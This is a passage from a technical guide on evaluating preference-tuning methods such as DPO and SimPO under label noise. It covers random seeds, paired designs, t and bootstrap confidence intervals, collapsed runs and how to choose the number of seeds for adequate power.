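The sampler is probably not the whole explanation, because the seed apparently did not change the starting LoRA weights either. Li trained the 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA, whose starting values are normally random, yet supervised fine-tuning, DPO and SimPO each scored the same under both seeds. Each pair of runs at that size therefore counts as one run. At 3 billion parameters, the repaired runs with seed 42 gave DPO 16.45% and SimPO 6.90%, exactly the scores from before the repair, so those two entries may be the old runs. If so, the DPO spread at that size still compares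 two orders, the old default and one new order.

In the 20-variant experiment, by contrast, every variant's accuracy differed between seeds, with standard deviations from 0.6 to 5.1 points, even for the twelve whose final losses were identical. Identical weights should give nearly identical answers, because Li's models also always chose the most probable next word. Either the weights differed despite the identical recorded losses, or something in the testing varied. The published numbers do not show which, so the standard deviations may not reliably show how much retraining changes accuracy.

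A few checks on short trial runs would catch most faults of this kind:

- **Data order.** Save the identifiers of the first few hundred training pairs. Two seeds should produce different orders, and two methods with the same seed should produce the same order.
- **Flipped labels.** Compare the lists of flipped pairs. With two independent draws at 20%, about a fifth of the flips in one list should also appear in the other. A complete match means that the seed had no effect.
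- **Losses.** Compare the losses after ten or more steps. DPO's first loss is always log 2, whatever the data, so agreement at the first step is no sign of a fault.
- **Weights.** Compute a checksum, a short code that changes when any weight changes, for the final model and for LoRA's starting matrices. Different seeds should give different codes.
- **A repeated seed.** Train twice with the same seeds. Any difference between the two results comes from something the seeds do not control.

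### Randomness that remains under a fixed seed

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. In the 16-bit number format that Li used, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Graphics processors divide long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and in some operations the threads finish in a different order each time. The processors usually add at higher precision, so the differences are much smaller than in this example, but they can grow over thousands of training steps.

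Rounding can also affect testing. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Changing the number of prompts processed together, the type of processor or the software version can have the same effect. A company that hosts a judge model may also change it without notice.

Li's smallest model may show this kind of variation. Before the repair, when the seeds should have had no effect, IPO scored 34.65% under two seeds and 34.19% under the third. The difference is six of the 1,319 problems, and Li gives no cause for it. Many operations have fully repeatable settings, which are useful for finding faults but often slow training. To compare methods, it is enough to know that the leftover variation is small compared with the difference being measured.

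### Sharing errors and data order between methods

In a paired design, every method trains on the same corrupted datasets, with the pairs in the same order. *PLC-DPO* uses the same corrupted data for every method. If each method has its own corrupted data, one may lose because its random draw reversed more of the informative pairs.

Suppose some sets of flips are harder than others and shift every method's score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Retraining adds another 1.0 points for each method. If two methods train on separately drawn sets, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

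$$\sqrt{2 \times (1.5^2 + 1.0^2)} \approx 2.5$$

If the two methods share each dataset, its difficulty cancels and the standard deviation of the difference between their results falls to $\sqrt{2 \times 1.0^2} \approx 1.4$. The paired experiment needs less than a third as many runs for the same precision, and sharing data takes no extra work.

Sharing the data order helps only if both methods respond to it similarly. Li's program uses the same order for different preference methods under one seed, so the repaired runs provide a rough test of this. The last column gives the spread expected if the two methods' scores were unrelated.

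| Difference from DPO | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Standard deviation | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | +3.0 | +2.7 | +3.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| KTO | +1.8 | +3.8 | +0.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| SimPO | −12.7 | −11.4 | −7.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

Pairing reduced the spread for IPO and KTO but increased it for SimPO, whose best run used the same seed as DPO's worst. Three seeds are too few to tell whether these patterns would hold with more seeds. SimPO differs most from DPO because it uses no reference model and corrects for response length, so it could plausibly respond differently to the data order. Experimenters should still use the same data order for every method by default, and calculate the spread from the paired differences, as a paired confidence interval does.

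Pairing cannot make up for having only one corrupted dataset. It removes the difficulty that affects all methods equally, but a particular set of flips may also favour one method. For example, a draw may reverse several pairs with very large reward gaps, which would hurt plain DPO more than a method that gives less weight to high-loss pairs. If every run uses that draw, the robust method's advantage appears in every run, and adding training seeds only makes the result look more certain.

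### A layout that separates the sources

A nested layout repeats the training within each of several corrupted datasets. For one noise setting, the experimenter can:

1. draw three sets of flips with three corruption seeds;
2. train every method twice on each set, with two training seeds that all methods share;
3. score every trained model on the same full set of clean test pairs;
4. subtract plain DPO's score from the other method's score under the same two seeds.

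Invented results for a robust method might look like this:

| Corrupted dataset | Lead over DPO, first training seed | Lead over DPO, second training seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 | +3.5 | +2.5 | +3.0 |

The average lead is 1.5 points. The two leads within each dataset differ by one point, which gives a retraining variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 0.5. The three dataset means have a variance of 2.25, but this includes some retraining variation because each mean rests on only two trainings. Subtracting that part, 0.5/2, leaves a variance of 2.0 for the effect of which labels were flipped, four times the retraining variance. With only three datasets the estimate is rough, but it can still help decide how to use the remaining budget.

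If $K$ is the number of corrupted datasets and $R$ the number of trainings per method on each, the variance of the average lead is

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{K R}$$

where $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance due to the flips and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance due to retraining. Increasing $R$ shrinks only the second term. With the values from the example, ten trainings per method give these results:

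| Corrupted datasets | Trainings on each | Standard error of the average lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three plans require the same amount of training. The first gives the least precise result for random flips in general, but it would look the most reliable because its ten leads would differ from each other by only about 0.7 points. The third is the most precise, but it cannot separate the effect of the flips from that of the training seed because both change together. That is acceptable when the aim is only to compare methods.

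The same layout can include the other random choices. The experimenter can measure variation from text sampling by having each trained model answer every test prompt twice, and variation from the judge by submitting the same answers to it twice. These repeats take much less compute than training, but they don't add independent training runs. Five trained models with four sets of answers each give 20 scores from only five independent runs, so the experimenter should average the four scores for each model before comparing methods.

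For most small benchmarks, a nested pilot at one noise setting is enough. Two methods, three corrupted datasets and two training seeds require 12 runs, or about $36 at Li's price. In the main experiment, each of the five reporting runs can use new flips, a new data order and new starting weights, with the methods sharing all three. The paper should list which of these changed between runs and publish every run's score and seeds so that readers can calculate the paired differences.

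## Means and confidence intervals from a few runs

After the runs are finished, each method has a short list of scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$, usually between three and ten of them. The mean, the sample standard deviation and the standard error are

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

and the 95% confidence interval is

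$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\cdot \text{SE}$$

The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution, which William Gosset published in 1908 under the pen name "Student" to deal with small samples.

If the experimenter knew the true standard deviation, a multiplier of 1.96 would be right for any number of runs. In practice $s$ is estimated from the same few runs as the mean, and those runs sometimes fall unusually close together by chance, which makes the interval too narrow. With three runs, the range $\bar{x} \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}$ contains the true mean only 81% of the time, and with five runs 88%. The larger t multiplier raises this to 95%.

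| Runs | Multiplier | 95% range for the true standard deviation | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.52 to 6.3 times $s$ | 2.5 $s$ |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.60 to 2.9 times $s$ | 1.2 $s$ |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.69 to 1.8 times $s$ | 0.7 $s$ |

Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, warn about their own results by giving the range of true standard deviations compatible with an estimate from three runs. A standard deviation of 0.5 points from three runs is compatible with a true standard deviation of 3 points. Going from three runs to five halves the confidence interval for the mean, mostly because the t multiplier is smaller.

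### What a bare "plus or minus" can mean

Suppose method A scores 71.2, 68.9, 72.4, 70.1 and 69.4 with five seeds. The mean is 70.4, and an author could follow it with any of these numbers:

| Printed result | What the second number is |
|---|---|
| 70.4 ± 1.4 | sample standard deviation |
| 70.4 ± 1.3 | standard deviation with divisor $n$, as Li used |
| 70.4 ± 0.6 | standard error |
| 70.4 ± 1.2 | 1.96 standard errors |
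| 70.4 ± 1.8 | half-width of the t interval |

A rival that scores 1.2 points higher looks clearly better next to "± 0.6" and no different next to "± 1.8". A paper can prevent this confusion by stating in half a sentence what its "±" means. For example, *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey et al., 2026) reports training each version of a language model with three seeds and states that its error bars are 95% Student-t intervals with a multiplier of 4.30, so a reader can convert them into standard errors or standard deviations.

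### Two methods on five shared seeds

Suppose we train method B with the same five seeds, so both methods have the same flipped labels and data order within each row below.

| Seed | A | B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2 | 72.6 | +1.4 |
| 2 | 68.9 | 70.1 | +1.2 |
| 3 | 72.4 | 73.1 | +0.7 |
| 4 | 70.1 | 71.9 | +1.8 |
| 5 | 69.4 | 70.3 | +0.9 |
| Mean | 70.4 | 71.6 | +1.2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 1.35 | 0.43 |
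| Standard error | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| 95% interval | 68.6 to 72.2 | 69.9 to 73.3 | 0.7 to 1.7 |

The separate intervals for A and B overlap for more than two points, and many readers would conclude that the methods do not differ. That conclusion does not follow, even if the seeds had nothing in common. For unrelated scores, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.63^2 + 0.60^2} \approx 0.87$$

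which is less than the sum of the two standard errors, 1.23. With ten scores in total the multiplier is 2.31, so the unpaired interval is 1.2 ± 2.0, or about −0.8 to 3.2. A lead of 2.5 points would have given an unpaired interval above zero, although the separate intervals would still have overlapped until the lead reached 3.4 points. The reverse inference is safe. When two t intervals from equal numbers of runs do not overlap at all, the interval for the difference excludes zero as well.

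The paired interval comes from applying the same formulas to just the five differences in the last column, which gives 1.2 ± 2.78 × 0.19, or about 0.7 to 1.7. The evidence for B is now fairly strong, although the means have not changed.

The two calculations differ because of how the scores move together. Seed 3 gave both methods their best score and seed 2 gave both their worst. If $r$ is the correlation between the two columns, the standard deviation of the differences is

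$$s_d = \sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,r\,s_A s_B}$$

Here $r$ is about 0.95, and the last term removes nearly all the variance. The unpaired formula omits that term, so it includes differences in difficulty between the seeds' datasets in the uncertainty about which method is better.

### When pairing is legitimate

Pairing requires two runs in the same row to share something that could affect both scores, such as a set of flipped labels. Sharing a seed number is not enough. *PolicyLong* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of building training data for long documents, with three seeds each. The older method scored 74.93, 75.15 and 74.84, and the new one scored 76.67, 76.60 and 76.65. The paper reports a paired interval of 1.19 to 2.14 for the new method's lead. But the older method did best on the seed where the new one did worst, so pairing raises the standard error of the lead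 from 0.09 to 0.11. The two methods select different training text, which may be why a shared seed gave them little in common. The paper's conclusion holds either way, because the lead is many times larger than the variation between seeds.

Pairing unrelated runs also tends to widen the confidence interval. With five seeds per method, the paired formula uses five differences where the unpaired one uses ten scores, so with zero correlation the paired interval is typically about 20% wider. With three seeds per method, it is about 55% wider.

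The experimenter has to fix the pairs before seeing any scores. In the example above, sorting both columns from lowest to highest would produce the same five differences. Someone with ten unrelated runs could therefore sort them and report the same narrow interval, but it would be worthless because sorting creates a strong correlation between any two lists. If the seeds were unrelated and the pairs were fixed in advance, the two rankings would have only a 1 in 120 chance of agreeing perfectly.

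Computing both the paired and unpaired intervals and reporting whichever excludes zero raises the rate of false findings above 5%. If the methods share flips and data order, the plan should name the paired interval as the main result, because the unpaired formula wrongly assumes that their scores are independent.

### Test pairs and training runs

The interval of 0.7 to 1.7 reflects only variation from retraining, because every run was scored on the same test pairs. A different sample of test pairs would also shift the scores.

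For a single trained model with accuracy $a$ on $N$ independent test pairs, the standard error from the choice of pairs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}$$

With 70% accuracy on 500 pairs, the standard error is about 2 points, so the 95% interval runs from 66% to 74%. Training more models does not narrow this interval much, because they are all tested on the same 500 pairs and tend to get the same ones wrong.

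Two models tested on the same pairs should be compared pair by pair. If only model B is right on 40 of the 500 pairs and only model A is right on 30, B leads by 2 points. Only the 70 disagreements contribute to the uncertainty, so the standard error of the lead is about $\sqrt{70}/500$, or 1.7 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of 2.9 points.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. In the design by Gao and colleagues, each prompt supplies four pairs, and a model that misjudges one may well misjudge the others. If the correlation within a prompt is 0.2, the variance is 1.6 times what the formula gives. Treating the prompt as the unit of analysis corrects this. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which tests image classifiers on several altered versions of each picture, resamples whole source pictures for the same reason.

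The designer of a synthetic benchmark can easily add test pairs. With 5,000 independent pairs, the standard error of a 70% accuracy falls to 0.65 percentage points. Reducing the uncertainty from variation between training runs always requires more runs.

### A difference that new seeds removed

Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, show the problem with an interval that covers only the test items. Their task gives a model an image and three plausible statements, exactly one of which is true. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 to 3,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 items. They trained every model they submitted with seed 42, and afterwards repeated the training at each training-set size with three new seeds. The table gives error rates.

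| Training examples | Seed 42 | Seed 13 | Seed 73 | Seed 101 | Mean of the new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 3.97% |
| 2,348 | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.03% |
| 2,600 | 3.5% | 3.8% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 4.07% |
| 3,000 | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 3.9% | 4.07% |

With the new seeds, the error rate shows no downward trend as training data is added. With seed 42, going from 2,000 to 2,348 examples cut the error rate by 1.0 point, with a confidence interval over test items of 0.1 to 2.0 points. That interval excludes zero, so by the usual standard it would show that more data helped. Given the new seeds, the 4.9% error rate now looks like the result of one unlucky training run.

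The item interval was correct, but it compared only two particular trained models. The one trained on 2,348 examples is probably better than its seed-42 counterpart on new items of this kind, which matters to someone about to deploy one of them. Hoque and Hossain wanted to know whether more training data helps, and to support that claim the interval also needed to include variation between training runs. Two of the new models trained on 2,000 examples had identical error rates but disagreed on 17 items.

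A paired t interval over the three new seeds runs from a 1.0-point reduction in errors to a 1.1-point increase, so the extra data may still have a modest benefit. Hoque and Hossain acknowledge that three seeds can rule out only large effects.

Pant and colleagues report both kinds of interval. They fine-tuned small models to answer in Romanized Nepali, using three seeds per model, and scored them on 1,000 test items by how much their answers overlapped with a reference answer.

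| Comparison | Difference | Interval over test items | Interval over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B minus Qwen 3B, chrF++ | −1.59 | −2.01 to −1.14 | −3.58 to 0.40 |
| Llama 8B minus Llama 3B, chrF++ | +0.68 | 0.26 to 1.10 | −0.98 to 2.33 |
| Gemma 2B minus Qwen 3B, BLEU | −1.08 | −1.51 to −0.68 | −1.65 to −0.50 |

All three differences look real based on the test items alone, but only the BLEU difference still does after accounting for retraining. A paper that reported only the item column would claim two findings that its training runs don't support. Papers that report only item intervals should label them clearly. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) averages three seeds before resampling the test problems, states that its intervals leave out training-seed uncertainty, and lists each seed's result.

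### Prediction noise and data noise

When a benchmark scores generated text, the answers themselves add uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates it from the uncertainty over questions. Prediction noise arises because a model can give different answers to the same question. Data noise arises because the test contains one sample of questions out of many possible ones. The two add up:

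$$\underbrace{\text{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{prediction}}$$

Suppose a model always solves half of the questions and solves each of the others half the time. Its accuracy is 75%, and the total variance per question is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Prediction noise, which comes from the random choices the model makes while writing an answer, contributes 0.125 of that. Data noise, which comes from differences between questions, contributes the other 0.0625. With 500 questions and one answer each, the standard error is 1.9 points. Averaging many answers per question removes almost all of the prediction noise and leaves a standard error of about 1.1 points, which only more questions can reduce.

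Wang measured these quantities for a very large number of model pairs. On most tests, prediction noise was larger than data noise once the comparison was made question by question, so averaging several answers helps a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by the following amounts to reach p < 0.05:

| Analysis | Difference needed |
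|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2 to 4 points |

Wang also offers a rule of thumb that, with one answer per question, the paired standard error of the difference between two language models is about $\sqrt{a(1-a)/N}$, the same as for one model alone. A reader can use it to judge a published win rate or accuracy without access to the individual answers. The rule may be too cautious for models that share a starting point and most of their training data, because they agree more often. In Hoque and Hossain's test, the seed-42 models trained on 2,348 and 2,600 examples differed in correctness on only 18 of 1,000 items, which gives a standard error of 0.4 points, compared with 0.6 from the rule.

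Clean preference accuracy is measured without generating text, so it has practically no prediction noise. Sampling extra answers helps only with scores that depend on generated text, such as win rates.

Noise from retraining needs separate treatment from noise in a model's answers. When a model answers the same questions twice, its random choices on one question are independent of those on the next, so they largely average out over a long test. But a training seed produces one set of weights that answers every question. If an unlucky seed makes a model 2 points worse across the board, a longer test only measures that loss more precisely. Wang's method for estimating prediction noise from individual questions therefore doesn't work for training seeds, as the paper's appendix explains.

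Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and tested each pair for a significant difference over questions. If the seed had no lasting effect, about 5% of the pairs should reach p < 0.05. More did on the question set nq, and fewer did on HellaSwag. On a test like nq, researchers who relied on significance over questions would therefore conclude too often that a training method is better than itself. Wang concludes that variation between training seeds is an intuitive standard but not the proper statistical one. That is reasonable for comparing two finished models, but the uncertainty has to include variation between seeds when the goal is to choose a method for the next training run.

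The same caution applies to one of Wang's examples, which follows two models through training on a set of 500 software problems. The paired difference has a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7 at a single checkpoint and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints. Averaging makes the comparison of these two training runs much more precise, but each model's five checkpoints come from one run and don't count as five separate runs.

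### Combining test pairs and runs

A rough calculation can include both sources of uncertainty. For each test pair, take B's result minus A's, counting 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and average it over the seeds. The standard deviation of these averages, divided by $\sqrt{N}$, is the item standard error. Then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{both}} \approx \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{runs}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{items}}^2}$$

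In the five-seed example, $\text{SE}_{\text{runs}}$ is 0.19 points. If there are 2,000 test pairs and the averages have a standard deviation of 0.25, the item standard error is 0.56 points and the combined standard error is 0.59. B's lead of 1.2 points is then only about two standard errors from zero, and the small test set could have produced much of it. With 20,000 test pairs, the combined standard error falls to 0.26 points, and the same lead is more than four standard errors from zero.

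The bootstrap does the same job by resampling, and it also works for scores with no simple variance formula. For methods that share seeds, it goes as follows:

1. Draw five seeds at random from the five, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep A's and B's runs with the same seed together.
2. Draw $N$ test pairs with replacement. If several pairs share a prompt, draw prompts instead.
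3. Compute the mean difference between B and A over the drawn seeds and drawn test pairs.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Every run must use the same draw of test pairs in step 2, because all the models were scored on the same test and an easy sample would have raised all their scores together. If each run gets a new draw, easy and hard samples cancel between runs, and the interval comes out too narrow. *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026) shares one draw across all seeds and models for this reason. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses the same layout but draws the runs separately within each method, which is the right choice when the methods do not share seeds.

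That paper also describes a flaw in the procedure. Some of the variation comes from the interaction between runs and items, because a particular run may happen to get particular items right. Resampling both runs and items counts this variation about three times, which widens the interval. The effect is usually small with thousands of test pairs.

Accounting for variation between seeds can change a conclusion. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of models trained on long records of people and households, one effect is 0.0037. Averaging the five seeds first gives an interval of 0.0004 to 0.0075, which excludes zero. Resampling the seeds as well gives an interval of −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, and the paper reports the effect as null.

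Reasonable methods of computing an interval can also disagree in borderline cases. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) computes three kinds of interval for each of 45 comparisons. The three agree on whether the interval includes zero in 31 comparisons and disagree in the other 14. No comparison had one interval entirely above zero and another entirely below it. A result that is significant under only one method is weak evidence, and the plan should specify the method.

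### Why a bootstrap over five runs is too narrow

The bootstrap works well for thousands of test pairs but badly for a handful of runs. It treats the observed runs as if they covered the whole range of possible runs, and it has no equivalent of the t multiplier, which widens the interval in case the observed runs happen to fall unusually close together.

With three runs, a 95% bootstrap interval always extends from the lowest score to the highest. A resample has a 1 in 27 chance (3.7%) of drawing the lowest run all three times, and the same chance of drawing the highest, but the interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end. If scores are symmetric around their mean, the true mean lies inside that range only 75% of the time. For the three leads that Jia and colleagues report, a bootstrap would give 1.45 to 1.81, compared with the t interval of 1.19 to 2.14.

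Resampling works better with five runs than with fewer, but the interval is still too narrow. In the worked example, resampling the five differences gives about 0.9 to 1.5, compared with 0.7 to 1.7 from the t formula. For normally distributed scores, an interval resampled from five runs contains the true mean roughly 85% of the time. Drawing more resamples doesn't help, because they add no information beyond the original five differences.

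Counting wins does not avoid the problem either. If B beats A on all five seeds, a two-sided sign test gives p = 2/32, or about 0.06. *Longer Records* notes that perfect agreement across its five seeds could not reach p < 0.05, and treats such agreement only as a consistency check.

With three to five runs, a paired t interval should be the main measure of uncertainty from retraining, and a bootstrap over test pairs should measure uncertainty from the choice of test items. *The Best Second Opinion* sensibly accepts a claim from its three-seed results only if the crossed bootstrap and the t interval agree.

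### When a run collapses

The t interval assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed, so it can mislead when training fails outright, as sometimes happens. Suppose a method scores 71.4, 72.0, 72.6 and 72.0 in four runs and collapses to 50.0 in the fifth. The mean is 67.6 and the t interval runs from 55.4 to 79.8. Without the failed run, the interval would be 71.2 to 72.8. Neither interval describes the method well, because the first extends about seven points above the best run and the second ignores the failure.

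The problem is worse when none of the observed runs has collapsed. If a method scores about 72 in 90% of runs and collapses to 50 in the other 10%, its true mean is 69.8. Five runs contain no collapse 59% of the time, and the experimenter then reports a tight interval around 72 that excludes the true mean. A bootstrap can't help, because it resamples only the observed runs. Even with a collapse rate of 45%, five runs would contain no collapse about one time in twenty.

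Pant and colleagues had such a failure when the validation loss in a repeat of one Qwen run jumped from 1.46 to 6.99 within 100 steps. They then defined a run as diverged if, after step 500, its validation loss exceeded 1.5 times its best earlier value, and reported the first non-diverged run for each seed. No other run met this definition. They disclose that they wrote the rule after seeing the failed run's test scores, so it can't count as a planned exclusion.

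Benchmark designers should fix such a rule before the main experiment, base it on training or validation loss, and apply it to every method. They should also report how often each method failed next to the scores of its successful runs. A team can usually retrain after an obvious failure, so a 10% failure rate adds some computing time. If noisy validation labels make the failure hard to notice, the low score is part of the method's performance, and the mean over all runs is the fairer summary. Excluding failures without reporting their number is especially misleading in a noise test, since the wrong labels may have caused them.

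### Show every run

With three to ten runs per method, a paper can print every score. The list shows what a mean and an interval hide, such as a single collapse, two identical runs, or a lead that comes from one seed. Jia and colleagues print all six of their scores, so readers can see that pairing did not narrow their interval.

A chart can show each run as a dot, with a line joining the two methods' runs that share a seed. In the text, one line per comparison is enough, such as this one for the worked example: "B minus A: +1.4, +1.2, +0.7, +1.8, +0.9; mean +1.2, 95% paired t interval 0.7 to 1.7; five seeds, each with new flips and a new data order, all scored on the same test pairs." If storage allows, researchers should also publish which test pairs each run ranked correctly, because readers can't calculate the item uncertainty of a paired difference from the averages alone.

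## How many seeds a comparison needs

The number of seeds depends first on the smallest difference that would change a decision. Suppose a team uses plain DPO and is considering a robust variant that needs an estimate of the noise rate. Switching would require rechecking a sample of labels and tuning an extra setting. If a gain of two points in clean preference accuracy would justify that work but half a point would not, the experiment needs enough seeds to detect a two-point difference. Lakens (2022), in *Sample Size Justification*, calls this threshold the smallest effect size of interest. It can be much smaller than the gain the method's designers expect.

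### Power and the number of runs

Power is the probability that a test finds a difference of a given size when that difference exists. At 80% power, the experiment still misses one in five real differences of that size. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the approximate number of runs per method is

$$n_{\text{unpaired}} \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}, \qquad n_{\text{paired}} \approx 7.8\,\frac{\sigma_d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

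Here $\Delta$ is the target difference, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs of one method, and $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the target difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

Both formulas treat the spread as known, so they slightly underestimate the number of runs needed. Adding one run per method to the unpaired result and two to the paired result corrects most of the error. In the earlier example, each set of flips shifted all scores by about 1.5 points and retraining added 1.0 point. Detecting a two-point lead in that case takes about 14 runs per method with separate flips and about six with shared flips.

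The next table uses the exact t test for unpaired runs. Its last three columns convert the result to points for three spreads between runs.

| Runs per method | Detectable difference | Spread 0.5 | Spread 2 | Spread 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 standard deviations | 1.5 points | 6.1 points | 12.3 points |
| 5 | 2.0 standard deviations | 1.0 points | 4.0 points | 8.1 points |
| 10 | 1.3 standard deviations | 0.7 points | 2.6 points | 5.3 points |
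| 20 | 0.9 standard deviations | 0.5 points | 1.8 points | 3.6 points |

For paired runs, the corresponding values are 3.3, 1.7, 1.0 and 0.7 standard deviations of the differences. Pairing therefore helps only if the differences vary less between paired runs than between unrelated ones.

Li found one-point leads with five seeds per variant, but these are far too small for five unpaired runs to detect reliably when the spread is two points. Kim and colleagues, also using five seeds, report gains over DPO of more than one standard deviation on most of their mathematics tests. With five runs per method, a gap of one standard deviation has a p-value of about 0.15, and a test would detect a true difference of that size only 29% of the time. Their appendix describes the seeds as rounds of sampled answers, so even a larger gap would be little evidence of what happens when someone retrains the models.

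Low power also exaggerates the leads that do reach significance. Suppose the true lead is two points, the spread is two points, and each method has three runs. Only about 16% of such experiments find a significant lead for the better method, and the average lead in those is almost four points. A reader who sees only the significant results will think the lead is about twice as large as it is.

Lakens notes that the usual target of 80% power has no solid justification. Raising it to 90% takes about a third more runs, which is reasonable if missing a better method would have serious consequences.

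Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about reinforcement learning on small budgets, applies the unpaired formula to a spread of five points. Detecting a five-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a three-point gain 44, and a two-point gain almost 100. Reducing the spread can take less compute than adding seeds. When Verma stored a model's weights in a 4-bit format instead of a 16-bit one, the spread fell to about a third, which cut the seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to about seven. But the format can also change the scores, and Verma withdrew an earlier claim that the two formats were equally accurate because it was based on one seed. Researchers who make such a change should apply it to every method and limit their conclusions to that set-up.

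### What it means to win every seed

If two methods are equally good, B beats A on all three seeds one time in eight, and one method or the other wins all three a quarter of the time. A two-sided sign test, which counts only wins, needs six straight wins to reach significance at the 5% level, which gives a p-value of $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or 3.1%.

Winning on every seed is stronger evidence when it happens in several independent settings. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) compares ways of constraining a language model's weights, with three seeds for most configurations. One constraint did worse than the simplest version on every seed at three training budgets. If the methods were equal and the nine comparisons independent, all nine results would go in the same direction 0.4% of the time. The evidence would be weaker if runs reused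 the same starting weights or data across budgets.

A sign test ignores the information in the size of the leads. In the earlier worked example, B led by 1.4, 1.2 and 0.7 points on the first three seeds. A paired t test on these leads gives p = 0.03, because they are large compared with their spread. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the leads are normally distributed, and three values are too few to check it.

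### How badly a pilot estimates the spread

The formulas require a standard deviation, usually estimated from a small pilot. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated 4.4 points from their three Greek-reasoning runs, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Using 4.4 points and 90% power, they calculated that they needed about 11 runs per method to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They lacked the resources for either. The required number of runs is even less certain than the standard deviation because the formula squares the standard deviation. For the 3.2-point effect, the two ends of their interval correspond to about 11 and 1,570 runs per method.

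If a pilot underestimates the spread, the experiment will be too small. With three runs, the estimated standard deviation is less than half the true one about 22% of the time, and the formula then gives less than a quarter of the runs needed. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives a milder example for a one-sided test. If a five-run pilot underestimates the spread by 40%, the experimenter chooses seven runs instead of 17, and the power is about 48% instead of the planned 80%.

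Colas and colleagues recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs per method and more runs than the formula gives. A smaller pilot can work if the experimenter increases the estimated spread before using it in the formula. Multiplying the estimate by 2.1 after three runs, 1.6 after five, 1.3 after ten or 1.2 after 20 gives a value that the true spread exceeds only one time in five. Combining the estimates from several methods also helps if their spreads are similar. Five runs of each of four methods give almost as good an estimate of the common spread as 17 runs of one method.

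The target difference should not come from the pilot, however. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of a robot-control algorithm in a pilot of five runs each and found a difference of 1,382 reward units, with p = 0.1. They calculated that ten runs per method would be enough to detect a difference of that size, and the test with ten runs gave p = 0.004. But the pilot's difference had a standard error of about 745 units, so the true difference could easily have been half as large, and detecting that would have taken about four times as many runs.

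### From pilot to final result

For a noise test, a workable procedure is:

1. Choose the smallest difference that would change the decision.
2. Run a pilot at no noise and at the highest planned severity, with the same sharing of flips and data order as in the main experiment.
3. Calculate the spread of the paired differences, increase it to allow for the size of the pilot, and put it into the paired formula.
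4. Write down the number of runs, or a sequential rule with a maximum number, along with the test and the treatment of failed runs.
5. Train every method with new seeds and apply the planned test. Leave the pilot runs out of the final result.

If the required number is too high, the experimenter can raise the target difference, drop some noise settings or accept lower power. It is best to make this choice before the main runs, when nobody knows which method it would favour.

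### Adding seeds until the result is significant

Even a single planned test at the 5% level can produce a false positive. Colas and colleagues compared two groups of five runs from the same algorithm and got p = 0.031. Repeated testing makes false positives more likely. Suppose an experimenter tests after five runs per method, adds five more to each if the result is not significant, and continues up to 25 per method. The false-positive rate for five such looks is around 14%, according to the *peeking problem* entry in Spotify's glossary on online experiments.

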